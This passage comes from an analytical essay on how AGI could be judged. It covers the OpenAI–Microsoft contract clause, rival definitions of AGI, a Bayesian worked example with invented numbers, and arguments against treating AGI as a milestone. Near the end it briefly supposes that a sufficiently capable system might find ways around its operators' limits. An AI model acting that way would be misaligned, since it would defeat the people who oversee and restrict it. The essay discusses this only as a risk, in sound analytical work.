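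OpenAI had a financial reason to want a positive verdict, and Microsoft had a reason to oppose one. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict. If ending revenue sharing saved OpenAI $100, Microsoft would lose $100 in payments, but its share of the saving would be worth about $27. Under the published terms, OpenAI started the process with a declaration, so it could choose when to seek a verdict.

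The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI published the same terms. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel no longer exists and OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI.

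The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause of dropping the clause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. A dispute about what AGI means does not seem to have been the reason, and there is no public sign that the panel ever considered a case. By the time Brockman said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had.

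### Who decides and who benefits

| Proposal or agreement | Who decides | What counts as AGI | Who benefits from a positive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's search | A few hundred experts | No obvious flaw after a month or two | The developer |
| Legg's search | Testing teams with full access | Success at typical human tasks, then no weak point after months | The developer |
| Chollet's criterion | Anyone who can devise a task | No more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | The developer |
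| Marcus–Brundage bet | Judges both men accept | Eight of ten tasks, as strong evidence | Charities Brundage chooses |
| Metaculus question | Metaculus, relying on a demonstration, the developers or a committee | All four tests | Forecasters who predicted the date well |
| OpenAI–Microsoft, October 2025 | An expert panel, after OpenAI's declaration | Not published | Mainly OpenAI |

The bet has the most detailed public rules of the three agreements, although neither man can make money from it. The contract had by far the most money at stake, and its rules were secret. Secrecy may have suited the two companies, which only needed to settle the question between themselves, but outsiders would have learned very little from their panel's verdict. They could not have known whether the experts had found a system with human abilities or one that could earn $100 billion.

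Choosing the judges matters as much as publishing the rules. A developer that invited its own experts could favour sympathetic ones, and experts hoping for early access to the next model might hesitate to be harsh. A panel from rival companies would have the opposite incentive and might call any weakness an obvious flaw. Marcus and Brundage's solution, which requires both sides to accept the judges, would also work for a flaw search if a developer and its critics chose the panel together before testing began.

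Precise rules can't remove the need for judgement. Metaculus specified the scale of the model car but still needs someone to decide what is "equivalent" to it. Microsoft and OpenAI avoided this judgement by replacing AGI with a payment limit and fixed dates, which an accountant can check.

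## What each kind of evidence proves, and how to combine them

What a test score or a discovery proves depends partly on whether general intelligence must include the capacity for discovery. If it must, a system that cannot discover anything is by definition not AGI, however well it does on tests. Otherwise, a discovery is only indirect evidence of generality, and a system could be AGI without ever making one.

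### Must a general intelligence be able to make discoveries?

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all". He gave this definition at Davos in January 2026, when Kantrowitz asked him, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, about Sam Altman's wish that everyone would agree we had already passed AGI and start talking about superintelligence. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become a marketing term. He had previously asked for deep conjectures and physical theories, and he now added new genres of art, such as those Picasso and Mozart created, and the physical skill of an elite athlete. He said a system would still be far from true invention however many Erdős problems it solved.

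Kantrowitz objected that a machine with all these abilities would count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done such things, though rarely. He would reserve the word "superintelligence" for things no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

Hassabis's answer has a gap, because a single machine that could match both Einstein in physics and Picasso in painting would go beyond any human who has ever lived. He partly anticipates this by referring to the architecture of the human brain, which Einstein and Picasso shared. On that reading, AGI is a property of a design that could produce either a great physicist or a great painter, depending on its training. But then two separately trained systems of the same design should be enough, whereas Hassabis asks for one system with the potential to do great work in every field.

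Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, says he shares this definition. He also points out that Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years when he spoke at Davos, but a few months later said "2030 plus or minus a year". The two ranges overlap only in 2031. Hassabis may have become more optimistic, or he may have meant something less demanding by AGI the second time. The remarks Marcus quotes do not show which.

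Legg sets a lower minimum in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), where minimal AGI only has to do what people can typically do. A system that met only a lower standard would fail at things we expect of almost anyone, while a much higher standard would exclude many people, even though we believe that people have general intelligence. He keeps full AGI as a separate stage because developers might build a machine that matches typical people without knowing everything needed for extraordinary feats.

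Hassabis's AGI is roughly Legg's full AGI plus physical skill, so the two could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Legg says he often finds that people with very different forecasts expect much the same things to happen but use the word differently. He takes some of the blame, because he suggested "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel as the name of a field of study, and nobody had defined it when people began to use it for a kind of machine.

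Legg's scale puts ordinary abilities before exceptional ones, but machines do not have to develop in that order. In the December 2025 interview, he said AI was still bad at tasks such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram and judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. Eleven months later, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Legg still did not think minimal AGI had arrived. This fits his scale, because full AGI requires the whole range of human cognition, not just one great feat. But an examiner cannot assume that a machine capable of such a feat can also do easier tasks, although that is usually a safe assumption about a person.

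### The argument from ordinary people

In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go much further than Legg and conclude that current language models are already AGI. According to Johnson, who described their work for the University of California San Diego, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second covers expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and they call this tier superhuman because few people ever reach it. They say leading models already meet the first two, and object that industry leaders demand discoveries from AI that nobody demands of an individual person.

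This objection is a good reason to reject Hassabis's standard as a minimum. But it concerns achievements, and someone who has never discovered anything famous may still be able to discover things. A child who works out why a drawer keeps sticking has found an explanation new to them. A definition of AGI could require discovery on this scale without excluding many people, so Chen and colleagues' argument is not a reason to drop that requirement.

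They also argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, whose understanding we infer from what they say and do. No single test is definitive, but the evidence accumulates. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects philosophers' replies, and Tim Maudlin's is the most damaging. He writes that a large enough look-up table could in principle answer every typed question correctly without being intelligent at all. Knowing that a human produced an answer without help from a phone is therefore relevant evidence, not a bias in favour of humans.

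Maudlin's point shows that the same behaviour can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. If a person can explain a difficult proof, we can be fairly sure that they can also count the lines in a diagram, because human abilities tend to go together, but a machine may be able to explain the proof and not count the lines. This does not prove that language models lack intelligence, since they are not the look-up tables Maudlin's point is about.

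Two further objections concern the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They reject the view that it also requires a body, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence and because the requirement is biased towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that their own definition is based on what humans can do. An alien that communicated only by radio might be highly intelligent and still fail it. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". If the two terms have different standards, evidence that a system has general intelligence does not establish that it is AGI.

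### Deutsch's objection to lists of tasks

David Deutsch thinks no list of tasks can test for the capacity to create new explanations. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he says this capacity is what distinguishes people, human or artificial, from everything else. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he adds that an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output.

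Deutsch's example is chess. Programmers have improved chess programs by confining them ever more narrowly to lines of play that lead towards a fixed goal. An AGI could play chess, but it could also refuse, aim for the most interesting position instead of a win, or invent a different game. Deutsch does not expect programmers to produce this freedom by adding one fixed function after another.

A marking scheme for new explanations would have to list the acceptable ones, and anything on the list would no longer be new. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* attributes another objection to Deutsch, that an observer cannot tell how much of the knowledge in a program's answer was already in its input. This is the problem of contamination, and the Copenhagen group's dispute with Anthropic over the enzyme system shows how hard it can be to resolve.

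Examiners do not need a fixed list, however. Dhar and colleagues reject a fixed set of tasks and define a system's generality as its expected performance over an environment of tasks, so examiners can draw a fresh sample each time. In their thought experiment, a robot designed only for handball and badminton fails at polo. An examiner who sometimes chose new sports would discover this failure.

A criterion can also be fixed before anyone knows the answer. For the Erdős problems, Bloom's list specifies exactly what a solution must prove, and Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before. Deutsch could reply that a proof need not explain anything, and that Bloom, not the system, chose the problems. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. This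 may be why he told Altman that he would accept a solution to quantum gravity if the system could also explain why it had chosen the problem.

People who fail tests are a bigger problem for Deutsch's view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked whether his theory fails if some humans cannot explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a limitation affecting 24% of the population had to lie in their "software" rather than in a fault in their brains. That may be true, but it means that failing a test never shows that a healthy person lacks the capacity. If examiners applied the same reasoning to machines, no failed test would count against a machine either. Deutsch does agree with Turing that we will know an AGI when we see one, but this leaves the decision to judgement without explaining how to make it.

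### An illustrative calculation

Whichever definition one adopts, a test result and a discovery are both uncertain evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

This example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 AI systems, 200 are AGI, so a randomly chosen system has a 20% chance of being AGI. Every system takes a test battery, which 90% of the AGIs and 30% of the others pass. Every system also makes one serious attempt at a breakthrough, and 30% of the AGIs and 5% of the others succeed. Within each group, systems that pass the battery and systems that fail it are equally likely to make a breakthrough.

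| Result | AGIs | Other systems | Probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the battery | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Made a breakthrough | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Did both | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Passed the battery but made no breakthrough | 126 | 228 | 36% |
| Made a breakthrough but failed the battery | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| Made no breakthrough | 140 | 760 | 16% |
| Failed the battery | 20 | 560 | 3% |

The odds before any evidence are 200 to 800, or 1/4. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 90 ÷ 30 = 3, which raises the odds to 3/4, a probability of 43%. The ratio for a breakthrough is 30 ÷ 5 = 6. Because the two results are independent within each group, the ratio for both is 3 × 6 = 18, which gives odds of 4.5 and a probability of 82%.

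A breakthrough is stronger evidence for AGI than passing the battery, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it. Most of the AGIs don't make a breakthrough either, so the probability falls only from 20% to 16%. Failing the battery is much stronger evidence against AGI, because only one AGI in ten fails. If a system makes a breakthrough but fails the battery, the two results roughly cancel out, leaving the probability at 18%.

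The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. After both the pass and the breakthrough, someone who started at 5% reaches only 49%, while someone who started at 50% reaches 95%. Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether the system is AGI even when they have the same evidence.

Nobody can measure how often true AGIs would pass a battery, since there is no agreed example of an AGI. Researchers can learn something about how often non-AGIs pass by giving the battery to systems that everyone considers narrow. If 60% of non-AGIs passed instead of 30%, a pass would raise the probability only from 20% to 27%. This rate depends on the choice of tasks and on the averaging rule, since more narrow systems will pass if mathematics can make up for missing memory. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores are not evidence that a system meets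 the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks do not test for all of them. But a pass would be no evidence only if systems that lack the requirements passed as often as systems that meet them. The weaker claim that incomplete tests give a likelihood ratio closer to 1 is easier to defend.

Maudlin's objection to Chen and colleagues is also about this rate. A person without general intelligence would very rarely pass a broad battery of expert tests, but a machine trained on thousands of similar questions might well pass. So the same score can have a high likelihood ratio for people and a low one for machines.

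Hassabis and Legg should draw different conclusions from the same discovery because they define AGI differently. Full AGI requires exceptional abilities, so perhaps 90% of full AGIs would make a breakthrough in a serious attempt. Starting again from 20%, a breakthrough alone would then raise the probability to 82%, and its absence would lower it to 3%. Minimal AGI requires only typical abilities. If minimal AGIs made breakthroughs no more often than systems with a jagged profile, a breakthrough would leave the probability at 20%.

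### When the evidence is weaker than it looks

The 60% for a breakthrough assumes that each system made one attempt. A developer that makes many attempts and reports only a success creates a selection effect, as with the Erdős problems. In ten independent attempts with the same chances, 97% of the AGIs would succeed at least once, but so would 40% of the other systems, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 2.4.

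| What outsiders know | Probability of AGI |
|---|---|
| One attempt, which succeeded | 60% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 38% |
| At least one success in fifty attempts | 21% |
| Exactly one success in ten attempts | 9% |
| Exactly three successes in ten attempts | 86% |
| No success in ten attempts | 1% |

A single success in a complete record of ten attempts is evidence against AGI in this example, because an AGI would succeed three times on average. Three successes in ten are stronger evidence for AGI than the single lucky attempt in the first row. Many failures are also informative, so the lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence against AGI only when a system has had few chances to make one. Real research problems vary in difficulty, which would change all these numbers.

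The figure of 82% for both successes has a different weakness. It assumes that non-AGIs that pass the battery are no more likely to make a breakthrough than those that fail. That assumption is implausible if the battery is mostly mathematics and the breakthrough is a proof, since a narrow mathematical system could do both. Suppose that 15% of the non-AGIs that pass also make a breakthrough, while the overall rate among non-AGIs stays at 5%. Then 36 of them do both instead of 12. With the same 54 AGIs as before, the probability is 54 ÷ 90, or 60%, which is the same as for the breakthrough alone, so in this case passing the battery adds no further evidence of AGI.

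GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath and its solutions to Erdős problems overlap as evidence because both reflect mathematical skill. A proof would be better paired with success at something that mathematical skill doesn't help with much, such as remembering a colleague's preferences from week to week or following the plot of a new film.

The two successes must also belong to the same system. If one model passes the battery and another makes the breakthrough, the first has a 43% probability of being AGI and the second 60%, rather than the 82% for a single system that does both. If the first model also attempted the breakthrough and failed, its probability drops to 36%. AGI Society warned against mixing up models in this way when people credited Astra with a proof that a stronger OpenAI model had generated. A company could combine the two models in one product, but examiners would then have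 to give the battery to the combined product, because the two models might work badly together.

Human help also makes a breakthrough weaker evidence of AGI. Suppose an expert chooses the strategy, and 40% of AGIs and 20% of other systems can then do the rest. More systems of both kinds succeed, but the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2 and the probability of AGI from 60% to 33%. Alpöge's choice of direction for the Riemann proof would weaken the evidence in this way, though nobody knows by how much.

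### Requiring both or accepting either

Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer must turn this evidence into a rule. With the original numbers, and still assuming independence, four simple rules give these results:

| Rule for declaring AGI | AGIs detected | False alarms among other systems | Share of declarations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the battery | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Make a breakthrough | 30% | 5% | 60% |
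| Do both | 27% | 1.5% | 82% |
| Do either | 93% | 33.5% | 41% |

Requiring both a battery pass and a breakthrough nearly eliminates false alarms but misses 146 of the 200 AGIs. Accepting either misses only 14 but produces 268 false alarms, most of them from the battery. It also detects only six more AGIs than the battery alone.

The right rule depends on the cost of each error. If p is the probability that a system is AGI, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real AGI, then declaring AGI is the better choice when

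p > F ÷ (F + M)

In science, a false alarm is usually worse than a miss. Other researchers may build on a wrong claim for years, while a correct claim can wait for better evidence. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%, and even a system that has done both, at 82%, falls short. Researchers would have to look for more evidence, for example by testing the system in other fields.

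Commercial decisions have no single threshold because the costs fall on different people. Under the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, Microsoft would have wanted a rule that required both kinds of evidence, while OpenAI would have wanted one that accepted either. These rules are less useful to a firm deciding whether to replace some of its staff. It needs to know how often the system would make mistakes in those jobs, and a breakthrough in geometry is little evidence of that.

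For safety, missing a dangerous system is usually a worse error than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold for taking precautions is 5%. The imaginary systems start at 20%, before any testing, so precautions should begin before the battery and not wait for a breakthrough. Failing the battery lowers the probability of AGI to 3%, but a system that fails because it cannot judge musical rhythm might still be extremely good at designing pathogens. A safety rule therefore also needs separate tests for dangerous abilities, whether or not the system is judged to be AGI.

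Instead of a breakthrough, examiners could require a system that passes the battery to survive the kind of search for flaws that Legg proposes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the AGIs that pass and 10% of the other systems that pass survive the search. Requiring both a pass and a clean search would detect 72% of the AGIs, with false alarms among 3% of the other systems, and 86% of the declarations would be correct. That is much better than the 27% detected by requiring a breakthrough, because a search for ordinary weaknesses does not reject a system for failing to make a major discovery. For minimal AGI, a battery followed by a search is the more sensible combination. For full AGI, examiners would also have to require breakthroughs in several fields, and they should expect to wait longer for a verdict.

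### The case against a single threshold

All these rules assume that it matters whether a system has crossed the line into AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay published in AI as Normal Technology after OpenAI's o3 model revived the argument about whether AGI had arrived. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and it had immediate consequences. They expect the arrival of AGI to have no such clear sign and no immediate consequences.

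Their economic argument is that inventions change the economy only as people adopt them. Firms have to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and governments have to adapt the law. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would not shorten these steps, so they see no reason for businesses to change their plans in response.

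Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do when given a task, from its power to change the world around it, which depends on the access and authority people grant. For example, a model that can prove theorems gains power when people let it order materials and direct experiments. Because people can withhold that permission at any level of capability, they reject the idea of a point at which humans inevitably lose control. The distinction is useful, but a sufficiently capable system might find ways around its operators' limits, in which case its power would depend partly on its capability.

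One argument is that all three ways of defining AGI are flawed. Definitions based on economic impact depend on the world as much as on the system. Whether an AI can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on people, which no laboratory test can settle. Definitions based on what happens inside the system are hard to apply because researchers cannot easily observe it. Definitions based on behaviour turn into benchmarks, and developers then improve the scores without necessarily making the system more useful.

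The reaction to o3 also counts against Deutsch's hope that we will know an AGI when we see one. When the model came out, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had seen AGI, while others thought the improvement was marginal. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the observers were thinking of different kinds of work. They conclude that people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect, once its effects are clear.

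*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether this view avoids AGI at all. It notes that Narayanan has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI oracles. Such systems would seem to need something very close to human general intelligence, even if people never let them act on their own. If so, Narayanan's real disagreement with believers in AGI is about how fast and how safely society would absorb it.

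Their argument is strongest against a declaration that triggers many consequences at once, such as a contract change, a new safety regime and a business plan. It is weaker against using AGI as a scientific category. A biologist can usefully ask whether an animal has language even if nothing dramatic follows from the answer, and researchers can likewise ask whether a machine has the range of human abilities.

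Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one possible exception to gradual change, which is that progress in AI methods might accelerate suddenly if AI systems could improve their successors without limit. They support early warning systems for this, but point out that a system could be AGI and still be far from such self-improvement, or be capable of it without being AGI. A regulator worried about sudden acceleration should therefore measure how much AI research a system can do without people, instead of waiting for it to pass an AGI test.
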